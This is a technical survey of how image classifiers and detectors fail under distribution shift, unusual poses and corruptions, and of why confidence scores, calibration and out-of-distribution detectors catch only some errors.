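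Rotation can't account for all of that. Many of the random positions were far from the camera, and most of the correct answers came from close views, so the network must often have failed because objects appeared very small. Still, Alcorn and colleagues could sometimes cause an error by turning an object only 8 to 10 degrees from a view that the network got right. They also added failed poses to the training set, but this did little to help the network recognise other objects of the same categories in odd poses.

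A later paper, *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022), kept the objects at a fixed size. It tested 38 networks on 17 objects, each rotated around one axis at a time in front of three backgrounds. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points compared with nearly upright views, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. All the networks did worst when the object was turned 90 degrees out of the picture plane. Even the best network mistook a tank in this position for a shield.

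Changing the objects' size as well lowered accuracy further, with drops of 24.5 to 78.2 points when they could also turn around all three axes. Multiplying the two separate accuracies predicted the combined result well for most networks, so several unusual conditions that are each tolerable can together cause a serious failure. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time on unusual sizes and 70% of the time on unusual rotations would be right about 56% of the time on objects with both.

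More training data helped, but only in networks that were large enough. Accuracy dropped least for a large version of Noisy Student trained on 300 million images. A version trained on the same images, but with about a seventh as many parameters, did no better than many networks trained on fewer images. Networks trained on 3.6 billion images did not beat Noisy Student either. Abbas and Deny suggest this is because Noisy Student's training images included rotated and slanted copies.

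Networks lost less accuracy on real objects than on rendered ones. Abbas and Deny also tested them on frames from videos in which people walked around everyday objects. Accuracy was 5.2 percentage points lower on average than on ImageNet-V2 photographs of the same ten categories, and four networks with very large training sets lost almost no accuracy. But someone walking around a bench never sees it from below, so the videos may have missed the hardest poses.

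*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) included multimodal models. The researchers rendered 51 objects and asked each model to choose between two names, so guessing would be right half the time. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table.

| Model | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
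| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People with unlimited time got 98.9% of the rotated images right, so the two Gemini models nearly matched them.

The test was somewhat biased against the vision-only networks. Ollikka and colleagues picked nearly half of the rotated images because Noisy Student got them wrong, and used its wrong answer as the alternative choice. The five networks averaged 54.2% on these images. On the rotated images that Noisy Student got right, they averaged 80.0%, still almost 20 points below their score on upright objects.

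It's unclear why Gemini did so well. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a multimodal model can process the picture again with both names as input, or that Gemini's training data was different. The first explanation isn't enough by itself, because GPT-4o and Claude also received both names and did much worse.

The closest evidence for the models of late 2026 comes from puzzles. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 visual tasks, such as folding, jigsaws and three-dimensional views, each with a standard set of puzzles and a set that differs from it. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.6% on the standard sets and 80.6% on the others, Gemini 4 Argon scores 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 71.3% and 48.7%. None of these models had trained on the benchmark's standard puzzles, so the lower scores may only mean that the other puzzles are harder.

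### Corruptions, drawings and selected photographs

ImageNet-C tests classifiers on corrupted images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths to ImageNet's validation set, which makes 75 altered copies, as *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes. The usual score divides a model's error on each kind of corruption by AlexNet's and averages the results, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. The original ResNet-50 scored about 77. DINOv3 scores 19.6, the best in its comparison, ahead of Perception Encoder at 22.7 and SigLIP2 at 30.0, although both are slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images.

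Such edits can affect a model even when it scores well. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far common edits, including changes in brightness and contrast, move an image's feature vector. They judged six large models from OpenAI and Meta generally not robust to nine types of edit, and found that the edits also lowered classification accuracy. Their measure is stricter than ImageNet-C's, because a vector can move without changing the category the model assigns. It also indicated how much accuracy an application would lose.

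Other shifted tests use renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) and photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong (ImageNet-A). In 2021 Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and compared it on these sets with ResNet-101, a supervised network with the same ImageNet accuracy. The table adds current results from Bolya and colleagues and *DINOv3*. "Names" marks models that compare the image with category names, and "labels" marks models that learned the categories from ImageNet's training labels.

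| Model | Categories from | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Labels | 76.2% | 64.3% | 37.7% | 25.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| CLIP (2021) | Names | 76.2% | 70.1% | 88.9% | 60.2% | 77.1% | 72.3% |
| SigLIP2 | Names | 85.0% | 79.8% | 96.6% | 77.4% | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder | Names | 85.4% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 76.5% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| Perception Encoder | Labels | 89.3% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% |
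| DINOv3 | Labels | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% |

The ImageNet-A photographs, which ResNet-50 misclassified, are no longer hard for newer models. A score of 92.6% may be about as high as a model can get without repeating mistakes in the labels. ResNet-101's score of 2.7% was not a fair measure of its ability, because the photographs were chosen after a similar model had failed on them.

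Sketches remain harder to classify than other renditions, but part of the difference arises because ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000 categories and ImageNet-R has 200. Testers may also help image-text models by naming the style in the prompt. The prompts in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* begin "This is a sketch of" for ImageNet-Sketch and "This is an artistic rendering of" for ImageNet-R. Supervised models don't receive this information, and images from a street camera don't come with it.

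Some multimodal models also do worse on drawings than on photographs. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether models can handle rotated pictures in four styles. In a test where guessing would score 50%, GPT-5.2 drops from 98.9% on photographs to 95.6% on sketches, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 94.7% to 90.3%, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 83.7% to 73.1%. GPT-5.2 does as well on paintings as on photographs.

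### Accuracy on the line

Each of the shifted tests is harder than ImageNet for most models, so a drop alone doesn't show whether a model is unusually fragile. In 2020 Taori and colleagues compared 204 models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test against its standard accuracy, and most of the points lay close to a line. A 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues named the pattern "accuracy on the line" and found it on many other datasets. A model above the line does better on the shifted test than its standard score would suggest, and Taori and colleagues call the difference its effective robustness:

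effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the standard score

The points usually fit a straight line better after each accuracy a has been converted to log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)). A proper study fits the line to many models, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. AlexNet's log-odds are 0.26 on ImageNet and −0.24 on ImageNet-V2, while PNASNet's are 1.58 and 0.95. The line through both is

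log-odds on V2 = 0.91 × log-odds on ImageNet − 0.48

CLIP's 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet corresponds to log-odds of 1.16. The line predicts log-odds of 0.58 on ImageNet-V2, or 64.1% accuracy. CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness is 6.0 points. ResNet-101 scored 64.3%, almost exactly on the line.

By the same calculation, Perception Encoder scores 80.2% on ImageNet-V2 when it uses category names, 4.7 points above the line. With the same image network and a simple classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, it scores 81.6%, only 0.6 points above the line. Training on the labels raises accuracy by 3.9 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on ImageNet-V2, but lowers it by 4.6 on sketches. SigLIP2 follows the same pattern and loses 5.6 points on sketches. Much of what these classifiers learn from ImageNet therefore seems to be specific to ImageNet, as the corrected labels also suggested.

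These values depend on the method. Both Perception Encoder scores are higher than PNASNet's, outside the range the line was fitted on. Using plain percentages instead of log-odds would change the two figures from 4.7 and 0.6 to 5.3 and 2.6. The version trained on labels has less effective robustness, but it is still the better choice for photographs like those in ImageNet-V2 because it is more accurate on them.

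Effective robustness can also be measured for detectors, using COCO, the standard detection benchmark, and COCO-O, which contains the same categories under six kinds of shift. The published figures imply that a detector's predicted COCO-O score is 45% of its COCO score. A detector built on DINOv3 scored 65.6 on COCO, so its predicted COCO-O score is about 29.5. Its actual score was 66.4, which makes its effective robustness almost 37 points. This large value reflects the weakness of the detectors behind the prediction as much as the strength of DINOv3, and three competing detectors also had values above 34.

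### Why some models hold up better

CLIP differed from ResNet-101 in its use of captions, its training images, its design and the way it picks a category. Any of these differences could have made it more robust.

Captions are the easiest to rule out as the main cause. Fang and colleagues trained models on the same images with and without captions in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), and found that the variety of the images mattered far more than the text. Results from later models support this finding. DINOv3 learned its features from images alone, yet its accuracy on renditions and sketches is within about a point of Perception Encoder's and SigLIP2's when all three use ImageNet's labels. A supervised vision transformer trained on several billion labelled images reached 94.3% on ImageNet-R, though under a slightly different procedure.

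An experiment with generated images shows how much variety in training data can matter. Fast image generators tend to produce near-copies of the same picture. In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) modified the first step of one such generator, FLUX.2-klein, to restore the variety of the slower model behind it. They then trained a ResNet-50 on 500 generated images for each of 100 ImageNet categories and tested it on real photographs. Accuracy rose from 17.1% with the original generator to 43.8% with the modified one, though the modification may have altered more than variety. Producing many more similar images with the original generator made little difference.

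CLIP may do well on these "shifted" tests because web collections already contain drawings, toys and odd photographs, so the tests aren't a shift for it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2023 by removing web images that closely resembled the test images, until the remaining ones were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own training images are. CLIP models trained on the rest lost accuracy on some tests but stayed fairly robust overall. In 2024 they separated natural photographs from renditions of every kind, and CLIP models trained only on the photographs did considerably worse on renditions. CLIP's robustness therefore owes little to near-copies of the test images and much to having seen other drawings. Its 88.9% on ImageNet-R is weak evidence that a model can recognise drawings after learning only from photographs.

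How often a category appears in the training data also matters. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao and colleagues, 2024) counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in five web collections and compared the counts with the accuracy of 34 models. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the count, so each gain of the same size needs several times as many examples as the one before.

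Perception Encoder identifies only 41.1% of the plants and animals in a 2017 collection when it has to match images to species names. On a similar collection from 2021, a simple classifier trained on the model's features reaches 87.0%. This suggests that the features capture most of the differences between species, and that the model was probably trained on too few captions containing species names.

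Accuracy on these tests depends on the training method as well as the data. Bolya and colleagues changed only the training method, using the same 2.3 billion captioned images throughout. Five changes, including larger batches and a higher final image resolution, together raised accuracy by 2.1 points on ImageNet and by an average of 5.0 points across six tests that included ImageNet. Adding random crops, flips and changes of brightness and colour raised ObjectNet accuracy by another 2.4 points. The harder tests had more room for improvement, so not all of these gains count as effective robustness.

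*CLIMP* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a network's design can matter more than the amount of data. It replaces the transformer in an image-text model with Mamba, a design that reads the image patches in sequence. The best version averages 35.2% on five variants of ImageNet, 2.0 points more than the best transformer it was compared with, but the transformer is ahead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The average lead is also small compared with the 51-point gap between CLIP and ResNet-101 on ImageNet-R.

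### Which differences go with mistakes

The shifted tests change several things at once. *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how errors vary with individual factors within ImageNet itself. Annotators compared each validation image with typical pictures of its category and marked which of 16 factors set it apart, such as pose, background, lighting, size or texture. The researchers then divided a model's error rate on images with a given factor by its error rate on all images. If a model misclassifies 20% of all images and 30% of those where something hides part of the object, the ratio for that factor is 1.5.

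Annotators marked pose, background, colour and pattern most often, but mistakes were most strongly associated with unusual textures, unusual subcategories and objects hidden behind something else. These associations were much the same across 2,200 models of different designs. Training choices affected which kinds of images the models got wrong. For instance, strong random cropping lowered accuracy on small objects.

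An unusual pose in ImageNet is more likely to be a dog lying down than a bus standing on its nose. The low rank of pose in ImageNet-X is therefore little evidence about extreme poses, and it need not conflict with the experiments on rotated objects. The ratios also show only which factors accompany mistakes, not which factors cause them. For example, an animal of an unusual subcategory is harder for a model to recognise, but annotators are also more likely to have mislabelled it.

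### Predicting failure from the features

If ordinary test accuracy can't separate a robust model from a fragile one, the model's features might. Chou and colleagues treat the feature vectors of all images in one category as a cloud of points. They ask how many dimensions the features need for a flat boundary to separate the categories at least half the time, after a random projection to fewer dimensions. For P categories, the number is

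N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

where D is roughly the number of directions in which each cloud varies, R is its spread relative to its distance from the centre, and Ψ, between 0 and 1, falls if the network has squeezed the clouds more than it needed to.

A small D makes the familiar categories easier to separate, but it can also mean that the network has discarded differences needed to tell new categories apart. Chou and colleagues first found this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, where those with higher D and Ψ tended to do better on new categories. In the RegNet_Y network that became worse at aircraft, D fell from 11.1 in the older version to 8.6 in the newer one.

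They then used D and Ψ to predict which version of each public network would do better on nine other collections, including flowers, cars and food. The two measures gave the same prediction for 14 of the 20 networks, and it was correct in 92 of the 126 resulting comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy would have been correct in only 41.

The 126 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Eight of the 14 networks belong to the RegNet family, so the method may mostly be detecting the effect of one change in training. On the three vision transformers, the method was right in 12 of 27 cases, slightly worse than guessing. The method also applies only to new categories. For damaged images of the old categories, Chou and colleagues found that ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, as accuracy on the line would suggest.

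Hazratian and Zia tackle an easier problem, ranking saved versions of one network from a single training run. They build a graph linking each image's features to those of its nearest neighbours in the same category, then compute the graph's complexity. On a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, lower complexity went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.88 (−1 is a perfect inverse ranking). The average length of the feature vectors, which is much simpler to compute, did slightly better at −0.91. Both measures could simply reflect how far training has progressed, because accuracy on new images also tends to rise as a network trains. The comparison of seven measures leaves out ordinary test accuracy.

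## Why confidence scores do not reliably flag errors

A classifier's wrong answers have lower confidence on average than its right ones, but many score just as high. Confidence is the obvious warning sign for errors on new, unlabelled images, but software that passes low-confidence images to a person and accepts the rest can still accept wrong answers. The overlap between scores for right and wrong answers usually grows on images unlike the training set.

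### What a softmax value compares

Softmax values depend only on the gaps between a classifier's raw scores, so they can hide a poor fit to every category. Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives a photograph of a bagel a raw score of 14 for "bagel" and 5 for each of the other 999 categories. The softmax value for "bagel" is then about 89%. A doughnut, which isn't one of ImageNet's categories, fits every category less well and gets 9 for "bagel" and 0 for the rest. The gaps are the same, so the softmax value is again about 89% and doesn't reflect the drop from 14 to 9, which might have been a useful warning.

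The confidence value measures how far the classifier's score for one listed category exceeds its scores for the others. Training does not turn this value into the probability that the answer is correct. The loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, even after the classifier has the right answer, and the training set has no objects from outside the listed categories, such as doughnuts, that would train the model to keep all its scores close together.

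*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, includes extreme cases of confident errors. A ResNet-50 labelled the surface of the sun "jellyfish" and a patch of verdigris, the green film on old copper, "jigsaw puzzle", each with 99% confidence. It made the same kind of error on a familiar category, labelling a fox squirrel "sea lion" with 99% confidence.

### Calibration

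A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts n answers into M groups by confidence and computes

ECE = (n₁/n) × |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_M/n) × |acc_M − conf_M|

where nⱼ is the number of answers in group j, accⱼ the share of them that are right and confⱼ their average confidence. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

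| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 95% | 92% | 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 |
| Middle | 300 | 75% | 70% | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| Low | 100 | 50% | 38% | 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012 |

The ECE is 0.045, an average gap of 4.5 percentage points.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't mean that a model's confidence scores can separate its errors from its correct answers. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes two hypothetical models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but its errors get the same confidence as its correct answers. Model B is right 40% of the time, and gives 60% confidence whenever it is right and 40% whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.4, which is far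 worse, but an investor who ignored every prediction with 40% confidence would never lose money.

Researchers long assumed that neural networks tend to be overconfident, largely because *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had worsened as accuracy improved. Several newer networks are underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 for a ConvNeXt that classified 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly. Its confidence was generally too low, averaging roughly 77%. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Hekler and colleagues did not test what causes the underconfidence.

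### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_C / T))

The badger's raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 for skunk, cat and raccoon gave confidences of 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2 these become 63%, 23% and 14%, and with T = 0.5 they become 98%, 2% and 0.2%. Skunk ranks first each time, so accuracy doesn't change. Engineers choose the T that makes the correct labels most probable on held-out training images, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes.

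On familiar images, this one number cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.094 to 0.016 and the older transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021.

Temperature scaling corrects the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one collection of images, but the gap is different on another. Suppose an underconfident model averages 77% confidence and 86% accuracy, and temperature scaling raises its confidence to 86%. On harder images, accuracy drops to 70%. The uncorrected confidence might drop to 68%, which is nearly right, while the corrected confidence might drop only to 79%, leaving the model overconfident by 9 percentage points.

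Hekler and colleagues found this pattern on real networks. Without temperature scaling, the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 on ImageNet-V2, while the older networks' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer networks, by 0.018 at the fourth of ImageNet-C's five corruption levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. It still helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A. It helped the older ResNet and vision transformer on both sets, probably because they were already overconfident and the shift made them more so.

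ConvNeXt's good calibration under shift may not carry over to other tasks. After Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose along with the error rate in every design, including ConvNeXt. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem with satellite images. Temperature scaling improved calibration on clear images, but on images with added cloud it changed the average ECE of models pretrained on satellite data from 0.400 to 0.403.

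### Answering only above a confidence level

Many applications only need errors to get lower confidence scores than correct answers, not exact probabilities. The software can then use selective prediction, answering when confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstaining. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered gives the risk-coverage curve.

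If confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, a classifier with accuracy a would make no errors until its coverage, the share of images it answers, reached a. For example, a classifier that is right 93% of the time could answer 93% of images without a mistake. Any further answers would be wrong, so its accuracy at a higher coverage c would be a / c, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows.

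Confidence scores do not reliably flag the errors of real classifiers. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on the small images of CIFAR-10, and the classifier got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. The paper then used 1,000 labelled images to set a threshold on entropy, a measure of how evenly the softmax values are spread, with a statistical guarantee that fewer than 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. The filter accepted 8,482 test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong.

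That comfortably meets the target, but about 174 errors, a quarter of the total, still got through. The filter also held back 1,518 images, roughly 984 of which the classifier had labeled correctly. If the scores had ranked every error below every correct answer, the filter would have caught all the errors while holding back the same number of images. The 5% guarantee holds only for images from the same source as the 1,000 used to set the threshold.

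Galil and colleagues compared 523 public classifiers on ImageNet. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy when it answered only the 47% of images it was most confident about, making about 235 errors in 23,500 answers. When it answered the most confident 80%, its accuracy was 95%, with about 2,000 errors in 40,000 answers. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, never reached 95% accuracy, however high the confidence threshold was set.

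Some of these confident errors surely come from wrong labels in ImageNet. But both models were tested on the same labels, so bad labels can't easily explain why one did so much better. Overall accuracy doesn't explain the gap either. ViT-B/32-SAM, another vision transformer, is less accurate overall than EfficientNet-V2-XL, yet its accuracy stays above 95% at every coverage below 50%.

Galil and colleagues found that distillation, which trains one network to match another's outputs, improved the ranking of images by confidence more than any other training method they compared. Temperature scaling usually helped as well. With more than two categories, it changes how much each lower-scoring category affects the confidence, so it can change which of two images gets the higher confidence.

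### CANARY

A common measure of how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.878 for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ordinary ImageNet images, 0.827 on the renditions in ImageNet-R, and 0.684 on ImageNet-A. A ResNet-50 gets 0.554 on ImageNet-A, so its confidence is nearly useless there, although the photographs in that set were chosen because they had fooled ResNet-50s.

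Shin and Kim looked in the features for information that the confidence lacks. ViT-B/16 describes each image with 768 numbers. A small change in them affects the top softmax value only if it has a component along one particular direction, so small changes in the other 767 directions leave the confidence unchanged. The distance between an image's features and those of known images can help flag errors, but most of that distance depends on how well the features separate the categories, which the confidence already reflects. Comparing an image only with its predicted category raised AUROC by 5.6 points when Shin and Kim used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined distance with confidence.

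CANARY first removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, which leaves 256 for ViT-B/16. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the new image to the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted category. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that category in a way the confidence score probably doesn't reflect.

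CANARY then converts both signals to percentiles among correctly classified validation images and combines them:

S = w × ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(typicality percentile)

The weight on confidence, w, is chosen on ordinary validation images and ranges from 0.70 to 0.95, so confidence always counts for more than typicality. But two photographs with the same confidence percentile can still get different scores. With w = 0.8 and a confidence percentile of 0.6, a photograph about as typical as most correct images (0.5) scores −0.55. One more unusual than 99% of them (0.01) scores −1.33, so the software would reject it first.

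Shin and Kim tested five networks, each on 77 shifted test sets: 75 versions of ImageNet-C, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. They compared CANARY with 19 other methods, including softmax confidence. The table gives the area between each method's risk-coverage curve and the perfect one, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over the 77 sets. Lower values are better.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
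|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.2 | 61.4 | 87.5 |
| SIRC (confidence plus the size of a feature remainder) | 60.1 | 59.3 | 83.1 |
| TrustScore (distance to the predicted category against the nearest other) | 69.3 | 62.7 | 89.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance (to the nearest category's average features) | 320.1 | 77.6 | 109.7 |
| CANARY | 57.8 | 56.9 | 78.0 |

CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and test set, and it was the best method in 308. The other methods were much less reliable, and Mahalanobis distance ranked ViT-B/16's answers worse than chance.

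The gains are small, however. CANARY closed 11% of the gap to a perfect ranking for EfficientNet-B4, 7% for ConvNeXt-B and less than 1% for ViT-B/16. In AUROC terms, it correctly ordered about 88 more of every 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer for EfficientNet-B4, and 8 more for ViT-B/16. It helped most where the confidence was weakest. The tests behind the count of 382 are also less varied than they seem, because 375 of the 385 combinations use corrupted copies of the same validation photographs. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and on ObjectNet, which Shin and Kim had kept aside, though a rival method did slightly better on CIFAR-100.

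CANARY can't catch an error if the image looks typical of the wrong category even in the ignored directions. Adding a cruder distance can make error detection worse. When Gogulapati combined two confidence measures with the image's distance from the predicted category's average features, AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881. That result comes from one small network trained once, but it fits Shin and Kim's finding that most feature distances add little information beyond the confidence score.

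### Predicting accuracy without labels

Even if confidence scores can't identify individual errors, they might still show how accurate a model is on a set of new images. One method chooses a threshold so that the share of familiar images scoring above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. If a model classifies 80% of familiar images correctly and 80% of them score above 0.6, the threshold is 0.6. If 65% of the new images score above 0.6, the method predicts that the model will classify 65% of them correctly.

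Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested this and nine other methods on 29 shifted datasets, 27 of them image datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the models' true accuracy, and called a method effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The table shows results for the threshold method and for one based on how often different models agree on the new images.

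| Dataset | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.794 | 0.973 | 5 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.742 | 0.926 | 4 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.503 | 0.197 | 1 |
| TerraInc (wildlife cameras at new sites) | 0.370 | 0.422 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
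| Waterbirds (worst group) | 0.219 | 0.473 | 1 |

The methods work well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used, but often fail on natural shifts. Shortcuts cause the worst failures. On Waterbirds, one method had a correlation of −0.960, so it ranked the models in almost exactly the reverse order. Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to overconfidence. A model that has learned to link blond hair with women will confidently classify a blond man as not blond, so a method that relies on confidence counts the error as a correct prediction.

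The high correlations show that a method can rank models, but its predicted accuracies could still be far from the true ones. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy already ranks models almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2, but it isn't one of the ten methods compared.

### Objects from no listed category

A classifier with no category for doughnuts needs a different kind of check for a doughnut photo, one that recognises when an image shows nothing on its list. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O to test this. They took pictures from ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000, kept those that a ResNet-50 assigned to a listed category with high confidence, and selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. Several other networks of the time could hardly distinguish these pictures from ones that belonged to the listed categories.

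Some of the pictures did contain listed objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined 400 chosen at random and found a listed object in 20.2% of those they could judge. In two other popular test sets, the share was above half. Such mistakes penalise good models. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background, a listed category, with high confidence. This was scored as a failure, while a weaker ResNet-50's low-confidence guess of "squirrel monkey" was scored as a success.

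Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 categories, and checked every image themselves. On these cleaner images, their best detector, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, still accepted 84% of doughnuts as familiar, usually labelling them bagels, and 98% of Galápagos fur seals, usually labelling them sea lions. The same distance combined with a ConvNeXt accepted every plain black, white or grey image, the kind a broken camera might produce, while softmax confidence rejected them all.

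The standard score for these tests is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar images pass. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for EVA-02 with 21 detection methods. The table gives the best result on each set, which slightly overstates performance because nobody would know in advance which method to pick.

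| Test set | Images | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 18.0% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

On ImageNet-O, the share of images accepted is now lower than the share that contain a listed object, so many of the remaining "failures" may be correct.

Fi-ImageNet-1k, the newest and hardest of these sets, comes from ImageNet's labelling errors. Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 validation images to which the ReImageNet annotators had assigned no category. They found a listed object in 962, couldn't decide about 980, and kept the 655 they could identify as something else, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray".

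The set was designed to be hard. People had once accepted every image in it as an example of the listed category, but over half show a close relative, such as another breed or species. Supervised models have probably also learned some of the same mistakes from ImageNet's training labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection to such methods. Neither uncertainty nor feature distance truly measures unfamiliarity, because a model can be uncertain about a familiar object, such as a laptop that might be a "notebook", and certain about an unfamiliar one.

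Image-text models allow another approach, because the user can add names for things that aren't on the list. The program computes

score = listed / (listed + extra)

where "listed" is the image's total similarity to the 1,000 category names, after exponentiation, and "extra" is its total similarity to the added names. If a doughnut's totals are 9 for the listed names, mostly from "bagel", and 21 for the extra names, mostly from "doughnut", the score is 30% and the program can reject it.

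How often SigLIP2 accepts unfamiliar images depends heavily on the names it is given. With only the listed names, it accepted 71.8% of the unfamiliar images in Fi-ImageNet-1k. Adding 5,000 dictionary words chosen to be unlike the listed categories reduced this to 68.9%. Rozumnyi and colleagues also had a language model suggest 20 lookalikes for each category, about 19,600 names in all, which reduced it to 51.3%. When they supplied the true names of the objects in the test, SigLIP2 accepted only 6.0%. Its features can evidently distinguish most of these objects from the listed ones, but only if someone supplies the right names beforehand.

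## Why detectors miss objects and faces

Unlike a classifier, which assigns a label to every image, a detector can return nothing. That is usually correct, since most parts of most photographs contain no face. But when a detector misses an object or face, the user sees no odd label or low score that might prompt them to question the result.

### No box, or a box that scored too low

A detector can miss a pedestrian because it never forms a box that fits the person, or because it forms a good box but scores it below the threshold. Both failures look the same to the user, but lowering the threshold fixes only the second.

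In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on street scenes from 31 European cities, with 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall. Their figures allow a rough split between pedestrians missed because the detector produced no usable box and those missed because the box scored below the confidence threshold. A box was usable if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.5. At a confidence threshold of zero every box counts, so any pedestrian still missed had no usable box. The table gives the share of pedestrians that each of six detectors missed. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of misses at a confidence threshold of 0.5 for which a usable box existed.

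| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Misses at 0.5 that had a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% | 85% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% | 82% |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% | 80% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% | 65% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% | 84% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% | 66% |

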